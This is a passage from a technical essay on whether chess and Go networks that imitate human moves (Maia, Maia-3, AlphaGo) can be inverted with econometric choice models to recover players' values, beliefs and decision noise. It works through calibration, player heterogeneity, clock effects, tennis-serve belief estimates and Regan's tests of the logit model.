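Economists often have data from only one environment, so they make up for the missing equations by assuming that they know the payoff of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In the bus model, this assumption removes 90 of the 180 unknowns, one for each mileage. The analyst can then solve for the other 90 exactly from the 90 choice probabilities.

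In the chess example, a wrong anchor can lead to a wrong prediction. The player's only option in the middlegame of this simplified model is to play on, so that option has to be the anchor there. An analyst who assumes that playing on is worth 0.5 in both middlegames will conclude that the player has a taste for the sharp opening. If the player in fact cares only about results, the analyst's model still fits every recorded choice, but it predicts 73% after the new reply when the right answer is 50%.

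Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who stops gets nothing further from the story, so zero is a natural payoff for stopping. Resigning could be the anchor in Go, because its payoff is a certain loss. But players hardly ever resign a promising position, so the calculation would depend on the probabilities of extremely rare events. AlphaGo's imitation network also predicted only where players put their stones, so it gave no probability of resigning.

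The analyst can anchor on a reference policy instead of a single action. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the policy's average payoff in each state is enough. This allows more choice about what to assume, but the assumption still comes from outside the data.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Some questions have the same answer under every set of payoffs that fits the choices. Reward shaping changes the value of all policies that start from the same state by the same amount, so it cannot change the difference in value between two of them. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies without finding the true payoffs. They calculate the difference using the logarithm of the choice probability in place of the payoff.

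In the chess example, always playing the sharp opening is worth 0.1 more than always playing the quiet one under all three explanations. After the new reply, the difference is zero under the results explanation and still 0.1 under the other two. The method is therefore safe for comparing policies under the existing transitions, but it can give wrong answers when the transitions change.

All payoffs that fit the original choices also give the same prediction when an option is removed, provided the transitions stay the same. If players choose three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a new rule bans the first move in that position only, the logit model predicts that they will choose the other two in a ratio of two to one. This prediction does depend on the assumed distribution of the choice shocks. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) emphasises that this distribution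 matters both in estimating the payoffs and in solving for behaviour under new conditions.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues studied the wider question in 2021 and concluded, as quoted by Rawat and Rust, that their results "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". Predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to assumptions such as the anchor payoff, but important classes of predictions are not.

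### What the rules of a game settle

Board games have much less of this ambiguity, because the rules set the payoffs and the position that follows each move. If players care only about the result, that rules out the taste and habit explanations. Only a function h that is zero everywhere leaves the known payoffs unchanged. The assumption that players care only about the result is much easier to defend than a guess about the cost of maintaining a bus, although people who play online for fun may well enjoy some openings more than others.

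The rules don't determine how the opponent will reply or how well the player will handle the rest of the game, so Q(s,a) is the player's own estimate of the chance of winning after a move. The two remaining unknowns are σ and the player's beliefs about how the game will continue.

Many economists assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Under that assumption, the analyst can measure Q from the results of recorded games and infer σ from the win rates, as in the earlier three-move example. Rawat and Rust point out that estimators that use observed transitions directly, such as Adusumilli and Eckardt's, also rely on rational expectations. Correcting the first-step errors does not fix a wrong assumption about beliefs.

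If the player's beliefs may be wrong, three moves give the analyst two log ratios but leave four unknowns, the three beliefs and σ. A 70/20 split between two moves could then mean that the player sees a gap in win probability of about 12.5 percentage points (if σ = 0.1) or about 0.125 percentage points (if σ = 0.001). To tell which, the analyst needs a further restriction on σ or on the beliefs.

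### Recovering beliefs from tennis serves

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, attempted this kind of inference with professional players. One player serves for a whole game, choosing each time whether to aim to the receiver's left, right or body. Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server wants to win the service game, with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They used data from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record professional matches point by point. Their main analysis covers ten pairings of elite players on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic.

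For each pairing, they estimated the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the server's chance of winning the rally if it does. They estimated one set of these chances from the outcomes of the serves alone, to measure the actual chances. For the other set, they looked for chances that would also make the server's choices of direction sensible, and they interpreted these as the server's beliefs. To limit the number of unknowns, they described the beliefs with 32 numbers and assumed that these stayed the same across matches.

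They also tried models in which servers look ahead to the end of the current serve, the current point or the whole game. In the whole-game model, every estimate of σ was below 0.001. With shocks that small, a server will mix directions only if they all seem almost equally good. The model could therefore fit the mixing only if the server believed every direction gave nearly the same chance of winning, and in most pairings it equalized those beliefs by making the server too pessimistic.

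| Server and receiver | Service games won | Win rate implied by the recovered beliefs, whole-game model | Estimated win rate with the best choice of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |

Anderson and colleagues compared the models by a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The whole-game model scored best for only one of the ten pairings. A model in which the server looks ahead to the end of the point scored best for four, one in which the server looks ahead to the end of the serve scored best for three, and a reduced-form model with no assumption of optimal choice scored best for the other two. They conclude that the servers' main problem is mistaken beliefs about their own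 and their opponents' strengths, and that an inability to optimise matters much less.

For Djokovic serving to Nadal, the estimate of σ depends heavily on the assumed objective. It is 0.097 if he is trying to win the current point and about 0.000006 if he is trying to win the whole game. The two models fit almost equally well. The units differ slightly, since one σ is measured in chances of winning a point and the other in chances of winning a game, but that cannot explain a factor of more than 10,000. Even when the payoff for winning is known, the analyst still has to decide whether the player is trying to win the point or the game.

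The estimated gains in the last column of the table are probably too large. Anderson and colleagues typically had only 100 to 200 service games per pairing, and a search for the best strategy will favour directions that happened to do well in those games. They knew this and tested the strategies against 500 random variations of the estimated chances, but they centred the variations on the same estimates, so any luck in the original sample remains. Choosing the strategy from half of the matches and testing it on the other half would be more convincing. Anderson and colleagues also lacked data on serve speed, spin and injuries, and they expect receivers to adapt to a new strategy.

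Most earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, found that professionals win equally often with left and right serves. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to accounting for the directions of previous serves. When they left those out, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings.

Another reason for care in interpreting beliefs recovered from behaviour is that people's actions can suggest a different strategy from the one they describe. In an experiment reported in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), college players named the spots they were aiming at, and the researchers calculated the best spot for each player's accuracy. The named targets were systematically too aggressive, but the serves centred on safer spots, much closer to the best ones.

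Applying the tennis method to Go would be difficult. A tennis server has to be unpredictable, so it makes sense to mix directions that seem equally strong. A Go player's opponent sees every move before replying, so varied choices more likely reflect differences between players or errors of judgement. Tennis also has few enough situations for 32 numbers to describe a server's beliefs. For Go, an analyst would need a formula for what players believe about positions that appear only once in the records. A value network trained on the results of human games could supply that formula only if the players' beliefs were accurate. Anderson and colleagues found that even the best tennis professionals had inaccurate beliefs.

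## Which training data would make the policy output a valid estimate

The economists' inversion works on a policy output only if the network was trained on games by players who fit the economists' model. Self-play games are a poor substitute for records of human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the first paper on the chess network Maia, reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. One strong version matched about 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so its choices did not describe players of any particular level.

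Training on records of human games can also produce misleading estimates. Igami notes that Bonanza and AlphaGo implicitly treat choice shocks as independent across moves, players, dates and games. But in real play, he says, players differ in style and strength, run short of time, and learn more over the years. Opponents also study each other, and experts never consider most of the legal moves.

### Players who differ

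Kang states the usual assumption that all the records come from a single expert policy. Suppose instead that a position has two sensible moves and that the players fall into two groups of equal size. One group plays the first move 99% of the time and the other plays it 60% of the time. A network whose input doesn't identify the group will fit the average, 79.5%. The log ratio of the two moves' probabilities (the log odds) is then 1.36, whereas the two groups' log odds, 4.60 and 0.41, average 2.50.

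With σ = 0.1, the pooled figure implies that the first move is better by 0.136. The value difference is actually 0.46 for one group and 0.04 for the other, which averages 0.25. With two moves and two equal groups, pooling can only pull the log odds towards zero, so the decision looks closer than it is for the average player. With unequal groups, even the sign can be wrong. If 90% of players choose a move 60% of the time and the rest choose it 1% of the time, the pooled log odds of choosing it are 0.16, but the average log odds are −0.09.

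Pooling causes larger errors when an analyst simulates the rest of the game. For example, an attack might work only if the attacker finds ten accurate moves in a row, and the two groups might find each move 99% and 60% of the time. About 46% of players would then succeed, nearly all of them from the stronger group. A simulation that draws every move from the pooled 79.5% would succeed only 10% of the time, because no simulated player is consistently good.

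An obvious fix is to give the network the players' ratings. Maia was a set of separate networks for different rating bands, and *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' skill levels as inputs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, Maia-3, which represents each rating as a weighted average of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. For a player rated 1500, the weights are 70% on the first vector and 30% on the second.

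The blend produces an output for every rating, including those with little training data. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that Maia-3's training balanced the data across 100-point rating bands up to 2600 and grouped all higher-rated players into one more band. When Carlson raised both players' ratings to 3200 in one middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 65% to 27%. Carlson doubts that the training data could support such a large change.

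Players with the same rating also differ considerably in the moves they choose. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) further trained Maia networks on the games of individual players. For a group of players with about 40,000 games each, the personalised networks predicted 59.3% of moves, compared with 54.4% for the Maia network closest to each player's rating.

Many of the highest-rated players online aren't people. Carlson checked the accounts behind high-rated games on Lichess, a chess website, and found that chess engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, mostly by cheating, supplied 12% to 42% of the raw records between 2800 and 2900 and 76% to 98% of those above 3000. An imitation network trained on the records above 3000 without a filter would largely estimate the choice probabilities of software.

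### Finding types that nobody recorded

If the records identify players but not their types, repeated choices by the same player can reveal the types. In the example with 99% and 60%, one choice per player gives only the average, 79.5%, which a single group of identical players would also produce. With two choices per player, 67.0% of players choose the first move both times, compared with 63.2% if all players were identical, which shows that there are different types. The 79.5% and 67.0% figures give two equations for three unknowns (the share of players in one group and the two choice probabilities). A third choice per player gives the third equation, since 59.3% choose the first move all three times.

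This calculation assumes that players face the same decision three times and choose independently each time, given their type. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, prove results for changing circumstances. Three periods are enough in a simple case where circumstances evolve in the same way for every type. The observed circumstances must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types' choices must respond differently enough to changes in them. If earlier choices also influence later ones, six periods can be enough, provided that behaviour follows stable rules and depends only on the most recent period.

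Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, estimate the types' choice probabilities with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The analyst first guesses each type's choice probabilities and share of the population, then uses these guesses to calculate the probability that each player belongs to each type. Under the probabilities in the example, a player who chose the first move all three times has an 82% chance of belonging to the stronger group, while one who chose it twice has a 6% chance. The analyst then re-estimates each type's choice probabilities, weighting each player's record by these membership probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

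Arcidiacono and Miller also allow the hidden type to change over time, which would suit a player who tires or loses confidence during a match. In their simulations, the method was fast and precise.

A chess player makes dozens of choices in a single game, which gives these methods many periods to work with. The harder problem is that most positions never recur, so an analyst needs a formula for how each type would play in a new one. Carlson's program Matilda has something close to such a formula. It starts from Maia-3's move probabilities and adjusts them using 32 numbers that describe a player's style. For a new player, the adjustment starts to improve predictions after about 60 recorded moves, or roughly two games. The style numbers place players on a continuous range instead of sorting them into a few distinct types. They were easiest to justify for weaker players, because predictions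 of those players' moves improved most.

### The clock, the opponent and the match

The inversion compares moves in the same state, so the state has to include everything that players respond to. A chess position doesn't include the time left on the clock, so Maia-3's training data leave out all moves after either player's clock first drops below 30 seconds. This removes the most hurried moves, but it also means the network's output isn't a valid estimate for them.

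Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested how withholding clock information affects a network trained on games that include hurried moves. They trained two networks of the same design on 1.8 billion Lichess positions. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on recent moves, and the other received constants instead. They sampled moves from each network and used the engine Stockfish to measure how much worse each move was than the best one.

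The network without the clock played too weakly when real players had plenty of time and too strongly when they had almost none. In severe time trouble, people made serious mistakes in 11.6% of positions, the network with the clock in 11.4%, and the network without it in 9.5%. To check that the clock itself was responsible, Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions fixed and changed the clock input to show ample time. The rate for the network with the clock then fell to 9.0%.

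So a network that ignores the clock makes value differences look too small in unhurried play and too large in time trouble. The average error is moderate. A drop in the rate of serious mistakes from 11.6% to 9.5% changes the log odds of avoiding one by about 0.22, which is 0.022 in value at σ = 0.1. Players in a hurry probably also make larger errors of judgement, which means a larger σ. Even with better estimates of the choice probabilities, an analyst who used one σ for the whole game would misread these players' choices as a lack of concern about losing.

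Another way to test whether the state is complete is to check whether earlier moves help to predict the next one. They would not help if the current position, the clock and the ratings held everything relevant. In *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), giving a chess network the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial gain from giving Maia-3 the previous seven positions, but no significant further gain from going back to 31. Earlier moves may reveal a plan, a prepared opening or the type of player. An analyst can include them in the state, but must then track them in every simulated game.

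(Kumar S also reports a gain of 2.38 points from the clock and time control, compared with 0.73 for Dziwniel and Lu. Since Kumar S used slower games, in which the clock should matter less, this is hard to explain. Dziwniel and Lu repeated a shorter version of their comparison with three pairs of networks and got similar results each time, so theirs is probably the safer figure.)

The state should also include the opponent, since a player may set a crude trap for a beginner but never try it on a master. Igami notes that experts study their rivals' past games for weaknesses and try to provoke mistakes, while the game programs he examined choose moves as if the opponent played the way they do. Maia-2 and Maia-3 take the opponent's rating as an input, which accounts for the opponent's skill but not for a trap prepared for one particular master.

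The match situation can even change the payoffs. Suppose a solid move leads to a win 20% of the time and a draw 70% of the time, while a sharp move leads to a win 50% of the time and a draw 10% of the time. If a draw counts as half a win, both moves are worth 0.55. A player who needs only a draw to win the match should value them at 0.90 and 0.60, and a player who must win should value them at 0.20 and 0.50. With σ = 0.1, the first player would choose the solid move 95% of the time and the second 5%. In records that mix equal numbers of the two players, the solid move appears 50% of the time, just as it would if every player were indifferent between the moves. An analyst can usually reconstruct the match score from tournament records, so this is one of the easier omissions to fix.

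### Knowledge that changes

If a network is trained on games from several years, its policy output is a valid estimate only if players' knowledge stayed roughly the same over that period or the date is an input. Suppose 10% of players chose a certain corner move in the older half of the records and 60% chose it in the newer half, after someone found a strong continuation. The pooled figure is 35%, which implies that players consider the move inferior by 0.62σ. They actually considered it inferior by 2.20σ in the earlier period and preferred it by 0.41σ in the later one, so the pooled estimate gets even the current ranking wrong.

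Igami cites standard corner sequences in Go as an example of knowledge that changes over time, partly because of game programs. Developers have begun to take this into account. The Go program KataGo includes an imitation network that takes a player's rank as input and, for professional games, the year.

Over shorter periods, online chess looks fairly stable. The personalised networks in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, trained on games mostly from 2019 and early 2020, predicted moves from December 2020 slightly better than moves in unseen games from the training period. But this accuracy is averaged over all positions, so a new idea in one opening could completely change the choices there while barely affecting the average.

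### Shocks to plans and moves that nobody considers

The logit formula assumes an independent shock for every move. In chess, two moves can begin the same plan in a different order, so whatever attracts a player to one will attract them to the other. Suppose 60% of players prefer a kingside attack, which can start with either of two equally good moves, and 40% prefer a single defensive move. The attackers split evenly, so each attacking move gets 30%. The formula then rates the defensive move 0.29σ above each attacking move, although more players prefer the attack.

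An analyst who knows which moves belong together can solve the problem by grouping them. The log ratio of the two plans, 0.405, then gives the attack a lead of 0.41σ. When people choose a group and then an option within it, economists use a nested logit model. In Go, the groups may be hard to identify because a move often serves several plans at once.

The formula also assumes that the player compared every legal move. Igami suggests separating the choice set (all legal moves) from the consideration set (only the moves the player thought about). Suppose two moves are equally good, but players think of one of them only half the time. When they think of both, they choose each equally often, so the neglected move gets 25% and the other gets 75%. With σ = 0.1, the inversion estimates the neglected move's value as 0.11 lower than the other's. The error is always in this direction, because a move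 that players overlook gets a low probability whatever its value.

The logit formula with a single σ could not explain why strong players almost never choose any of the hundreds of hopeless moves in a Go position, but small consideration sets might. Small sets would also fit the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding, which Carlson cites, that even chess masters examine only a few moves in depth.

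Move records alone don't show which moves a player considered. In Carlson's data, Maia-3's sixteen most probable moves included the one played in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7% for those above 3000. An analyst could therefore leave out most legal moves and still predict almost as well. But a move ranks in the top sixteen because people often play it, whether or not this player considered it. Records of players thinking aloud would be more informative. Thinking times might also help, since a long pause suggests that the player compared alternatives, though these may not have included the best moves.

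### Moves with almost no data

Suppose a network gives one move a probability of 0.0001 and another 0.000001. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 100, is 4.6, so the inversion gives a value difference of 4.6σ. At σ = 0.1 this is 0.46, nearly half the distance between a certain loss and a certain win. But the whole difference may come from smoothing, in which the network applies what it learned from other positions.

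Training does very little to correct such a number. If people play the second move 0.01% of the time, the network's estimate is too low by a factor of 100, but this error raises its average log loss in that position by only about 0.0004. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the move played. Maia-3's average log loss was 1.10 in Carlson's tests on players rated 2500 and above, so a developer who looked only at the overall loss would not notice the difference.

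An analyst using direct counts would need 100 million visits to the same position to observe a one-in-a-million move about 100 times, which gives a margin of roughly 10%. Averaging over similar positions reduces the visits needed to each one, but it assumes that the move is equally unlikely in all of them. It is safer to restrict the inversion to moves that people play reasonably often and to report the others only as rare.

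The support of the data is the set of positions and moves that occur with positive probability. In the logit model, that includes every legal move in any position the players reach, so unlimited records would eventually cover them all. A network will also produce percentages for positions the players never reach, such as a chess position with five white queens, but two networks that fit the records equally well may give completely different percentages there. The records contain no choices from such positions, so they cannot show which network is right or how players would value the moves. More games of the same kind would not help, but games from players who do reach those positions could.

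AlphaGo's reinforced policy and search led to positions that strong amateurs might rarely have reached. In those positions, the imitation network's probabilities were extrapolations when read as estimates of how people choose.

### Calibration

Networks have become much better at predicting human moves in chess. Monroe and colleagues compared several networks on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, after removing openings and time scrambles. One of them, Allie from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), works from the sequence of moves.

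| Network | Inputs that describe the players or the game so far | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the closest rating band | Rating band of the player to move | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Both ratings | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | All earlier moves, ratings and the time control | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Both ratings and the previous seven positions | 57.1% |

On newer games that included bullet chess and time scrambles, Dziwniel and Lu's largest network predicted 56.8% of moves and Maia-3 predicted 55.5%. The gap was 4.9 percentage points in severe time trouble, and most of that gap disappeared when Dziwniel and Lu replaced the clock information with clock information from other games.

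Every figure in these comparisons is a top-move accuracy, the share of positions in which the player chose the network's most probable move. The inversion depends instead on calibration. A network is well calibrated if, when it gives a move a probability of 20%, people play that move about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The table below shows why accuracy can't establish calibration. The true choice probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, and all three networks give the highest probability to the same move.

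| Network's probabilities | Top-move accuracy | Average probability given to the move played | Average log loss | First move's lead over the second, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% (correct) | 70% | 54% | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| 98%, 1.5%, 0.5% | 70% | 69% | 1.38 | 0.418 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 70% | 38% | 0.99 | 0.013 |

Only the log loss favours the correct probabilities. The average probability given to the move played, which *UniMaia* (2026) reports as expected accuracy, favours the overconfident network. A chart in *Maia-2* shows that the *Maia-2* network nearly always gives the moves people played a higher probability than Maia does. Better estimates would produce this pattern, but overconfidence could also produce it.

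Researchers have a practical reason to rely on accuracy. *StudentSim* (2026), which uses chess players to test simulated students, explains that a player's record has one move per position, so there is no observed distribution to compare with the network's for any one position. Researchers can still check the probabilities by grouping predictions from many positions. Of 10,000 moves to which a network gives a 20% probability, about 2,000 should appear in the games, with a standard error of only 40 if the positions are independent.

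*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* does a check of this kind, plotting how often the top move was correct against the probability the network gave it, for the personalised networks and for the Maia network trained on players rated around 1900. For all of them, the probability predicted the accuracy well. This makes the kind of overconfidence in the table unlikely for the favourite move. But if the favourite has the right probability of 70%, the other two moves could still have 20% and 10%, or 29% and 1%. The value differences depend on that division, which a check on top moves doesn't test.

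The paper on Allie also reports an average calibration error of 49 rating points, but this is the gap between the program's playing strength and that of the people it imitates. A program could lose as often as a 1500-rated player while making quite different mistakes.

Log loss is more informative than accuracy and can improve when accuracy doesn't. When Carlson added the style numbers to Matilda, the log loss for players rated 2500 and above fell from 1.070 to 1.066, while accuracy stayed at 62.8%. The probabilities had improved slightly without changing which moves came first. A lower log loss shows that one network is better than another, but not how far the better one is from the true choice probabilities, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for these players.

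A network's percentages can also be right on average but wrong in an identifiable kind of position. Carlson examined players rated 2800 and above in positions where Maia-3's most probable move was, according to Stockfish, at least a pawn worse than the best alternative. These positions made up about 5% of the sample. The players avoided the bad move 69% of the time, against a baseline of 35%, and those rated above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time. Giving Matilda the engine's evaluations reduced its log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. Strong players seem to use calculation to avoid mistakes that Maia-3 predicts they will make. In those positions, the inversion would imply that the players valued a losing move that most of them had recognised as bad.

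Good calibration would not solve the problem of mixed groups either. In the example with 99% and 60%, a network that outputs 79.5% is perfectly calibrated for the players as a whole, but its log odds are wrong for everyone. Adding more players from the same mixture would only make the 79.5% estimate more precise. A stricter test groups the predictions by something the network does not receive, such as the player's identity, the date or the clock, and checks calibration within each group. Dziwniel and Lu's comparison of mistakes at different clock times is close to this test, and it revealed an error that an average over all positions would have hidden.

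## Whether value outputs agree with policy outputs and with actual results

Researchers can check a value output against the results of finished games, much as they check a policy output against recorded moves. They can also compare the two outputs. If players choose moves according to how well they expect to do, moves with high policy probabilities should lead to positions with high values for the player. Both checks depend on what the value output estimates.

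### Which value the output estimates

A value output estimates the average result when the players in the network's training games continue from a position, or from positions that the network treats as similar.

In the example with three moves, players choose them with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose that game records show win rates of 0.60 after the first move and 0.50 after the second. The natural log of the ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.253, so σ is 0.10/1.253, or about 0.080. The logit formula then predicts a win rate of about 0.445 after the third move. If that prediction is right, three different numbers could each be called the position's value.

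| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Average result of these players | 0.564 |
| Hotz and Miller's value, counting only the choice shock at this move | 0.628 |
| Value under perfect play, if there are no draws | 0 or 1 |

A value output fitted to these players' results should be close to 0.564, which is 0.129 on the scale from −1 to 1.

Hotz and Miller's value also counts the shocks at all later decisions, so their total contribution can be much larger than the difference of 0.064 between the first two rows. If each of the player's next 50 decisions added another 0.064, with no discounting, the shocks would add 3.2, while a win is worth only 1 more than a loss. A player who valued future shocks this way would also want to prolong the game, because two extra decisions would be worth 0.128, more than the first move's lead of 0.10 over the second.

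Igami avoids this problem by treating the shocks as temporary. Q is then the chance of winning, so an analyst can compare log ratios directly with win rates.

### Value outputs as forecasts of results

AlphaGo's first value network memorised the results of the human games it was trained on. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone, so the network could reduce its error by identifying which game a position came from. Silver and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games outside the training set.

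With self-play positions instead, the errors were 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the network was no longer memorising much. The drop in test error from 0.37 is harder to interpret, because self-play games may be easier to predict than human ones.

This network still predicted the results of human games fairly well. On positions from expert games, it was consistently more accurate than the average result of 100 games played out by AlphaGo's fast logit policy. It was nearly as accurate as games played out by the reinforced policy, with 15,000 times less computation.

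A low squared error does not guarantee accurate values, though. Suppose a player wins 70% of games from a position, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The correct forecast, 0.70, has an average squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.60 has one of 0.22. That 0.10 error in the forecast is as large as the gap between the first two moves in the example, but it raises the average squared error by only 0.01. A calibration check is a more direct test, in which an analyst collects positions with forecasts near 0.70 and counts how many of those games the player won.

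Whether value outputs agree with actual results can depend on whose games the analyst counts. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 common opening positions that the chess engine Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equal. In a sample of Lichess games from October 2025, players reached these positions 16.1 million times. Park estimated White's expected score in each game from the players' ratings and the time control, then subtracted it from the actual score. A position's skew is the average of these differences.

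To test whether the skews were due to chance, Park split the accounts into two groups and measured every skew in both. If a position's skew was one percentage point above the average for its opening family in the first group, it was on average 0.69 points above in the second. Random error in the first measurement reduces this figure, and it rose to 0.94 among the most popular positions, which had the most data. The skews also reappeared in games from June 2026. They were usually small, with a median of about 1.8 percentage points, but a Stockfish evaluation of zero did not exactly predict these players' results.

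Park's data do not show whether some positions are harder for one side or are chosen by players who know them especially well. This matters little for forecasting the results of similar games, but it matters more for comparing moves, because the players who choose one move may be better prepared than those who choose another.

Many engines also measure an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, and the conversion to win probability depends on the players. According to Park, Lichess's conversion formula is based on games by players rated around 2300, while Stockfish's is based on games Stockfish played against itself. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan noted in *sliding scale problems* (2018) that an extra pawn matters little between beginners but nearly decides the game if Magnus Carlsen has it. An analyst who used one conversion for everyone could mistake this difference in a pawn's value for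 a difference in σ.

### A test that uses both outputs

The structural reading makes a prediction that an analyst can test. For two moves a and b in the same position, the logit model requires

log[ p(a|s) / p(b|s) ] = (1/σ) · [ Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ]

The policy output gives the left side. For the right side, the analyst takes the value output for the position after each move. That value is from the opponent's point of view, so the player's win probability is Q(s,a) = [1 − v(f(s,a))]/2.

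| Move | Choice probability | Log ratio of first move to this one | Opponent's value output after the move | Player's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1.253 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.10 | 1.946 | 0.11 (predicted) | 0.445 (predicted) |

The analyst then plots the log ratios against the differences in win probability for many pairs of moves in many positions. The points should lie along a straight line through the origin with slope 1/σ, which is about 12.5 in the example. On the scale from −1 to 1, the slope is half as steep. The first two moves alone cannot test the model, because some σ always fits them if the more popular move wins more often. The third move provides a test, because its point would be far from the line if it won 30% of the time instead of 44.5%.

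Another version of the test starts from the value output for the position before the move. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), a robotics paper, uses the same inversion to get values from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. With σ for the paper's temperature, its formula is

Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log p(a|s) + σ × entropy of the policy

Here V is the average over the policy's actions, so it corresponds to a value output. Putting 0.564 into the formula gives back 0.60, 0.50 and 0.445 for the three moves. An analyst could test the paper's assumption that the policy has the logit form by comparing these figures with the value outputs after each move.

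The policy and value outputs must describe the same players. AlphaGo's do not, because it combined a policy trained on human moves with values for a policy improved by reinforcement learning. AlphaZero's outputs come from the same program, but its search links them by a formula other than the logit. It would be better to pair a network that predicts human moves with one trained on the results of the same people's games. The self-play program KLENT could serve as a control. Its training rule leads towards the logit formula with a known σ of 0.03, so the slope should be about 33 when values are measured from −1 to 1. If a fully trained KLENT failed the test, the problem would probably lie in the networks' errors or in the test itself.

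A failed test on human data would show that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one. The players might misjudge their chances or overlook some moves, σ might differ between positions, or the shocks might have another distribution. The value network could also be inaccurate, even if the players fit the model perfectly. If random errors in the value differences have a quarter of the variance of the true differences, the fitted slope falls by a fifth, from 12.5 to 10, and the analyst estimates σ as 0.10 instead of 0.080. Training two value networks on separate games would help, because the analyst could rely on the part of the differences common to both.

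A straight line would be good evidence that people choose moves roughly in proportion to how well those moves work for them, as the logit formula requires. It would not prove that each player weighed the chances, because players who copied successful opponents could produce much the same line.

### Human choices and engine values

Nobody seems to have published this regression for the policy and value outputs of a game-playing network. The closest work compares people's moves with an engine's values. In *London Calling* (2018), Regan, who builds statistical models of chess players to detect cheating, tested the logit formula on 168 games from an 1883 London tournament. After he removed very one-sided positions, 10,289 decisions remained. He used Stockfish 7 to value the moves and chose σ so that the model correctly predicted how often players chose the engine's best move.

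The model predicted that players would lose an average of 0.145 pawns per move, when they actually lost 0.270. It also gave the second and third moves too little probability. Raising the value differences to a power before applying the formula corrected the predicted average loss but made the predictions for those two moves worse.

| Move, in the engine's order | Players' choices | Logit | Logit with a power | Double-log model |
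|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Second | 16.9% | 13.8% | 10.9% | 17.4% |
| Third | 9.3% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| Tenth | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The double-log model in the last column fits much better. It replaces the straight line with

log(1/p_i) = log(1/p_1) · exp[ (gap/s)^c ]

where p_1 is the probability of the best move, "gap" is how much worse move i is, and s and c are fitted. Regan reports that the model also works for other tournaments, although it predicts too many very large errors. For mistakes of four pawns or more, it predicted 0.67% of moves and the players made 0.34%.

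The example shows that the two models can be hard to tell apart. Regan's fitted values of c are roughly one half. If we use that exponent with win probabilities, the double-log model predicts a win rate of 0.447 after the third move, almost the same as the logit's 0.445. But the models' predictions differ if a rule bans the third move. The logit keeps the other two moves in a ratio of 3.5 to 1, at 78% and 22%, while the double-log model changes the ratio to about 2.9 to 1, at 74% and 26%. A good test therefore needs positions with different sets of alternatives.

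Regan's result is evidence against treating human move probabilities as logit choices over engine values, but it is weaker evidence against treating them as logit choices over the players' own values. Stockfish's evaluations assume much stronger play than that of 1883, so a relationship that is linear in the players' own chances could be curved when measured in pawns. Regan also fitted one σ to the whole tournament, so differences in player strength or position difficulty could produce a curve too. He tried other definitions of value and other fitting methods, but the logit model failed with all of them.

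His course notes from 2024, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, describe a simpler failure. When an engine rated two moves as exactly equal and best, players chose the one it happened to list first 58% of the time, whereas the logit formula predicts an even split. With σ at 0.080, the 58% implies a difference of about 0.026 in win probability between moves the engine rated equal.

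Regan found a reason for this in the engine's shallower searches, where the second move usually looked worse. It caught up only later in the search. People seem to respond to the values a shallower search would give, and using those values raised the share of moves Regan predicted correctly by two to three percentage points. This fits a structural reading in which people act on their own, sometimes mistaken, estimates. The policy output would then give information about those estimates, and the deeper engine values would be the wrong comparison.

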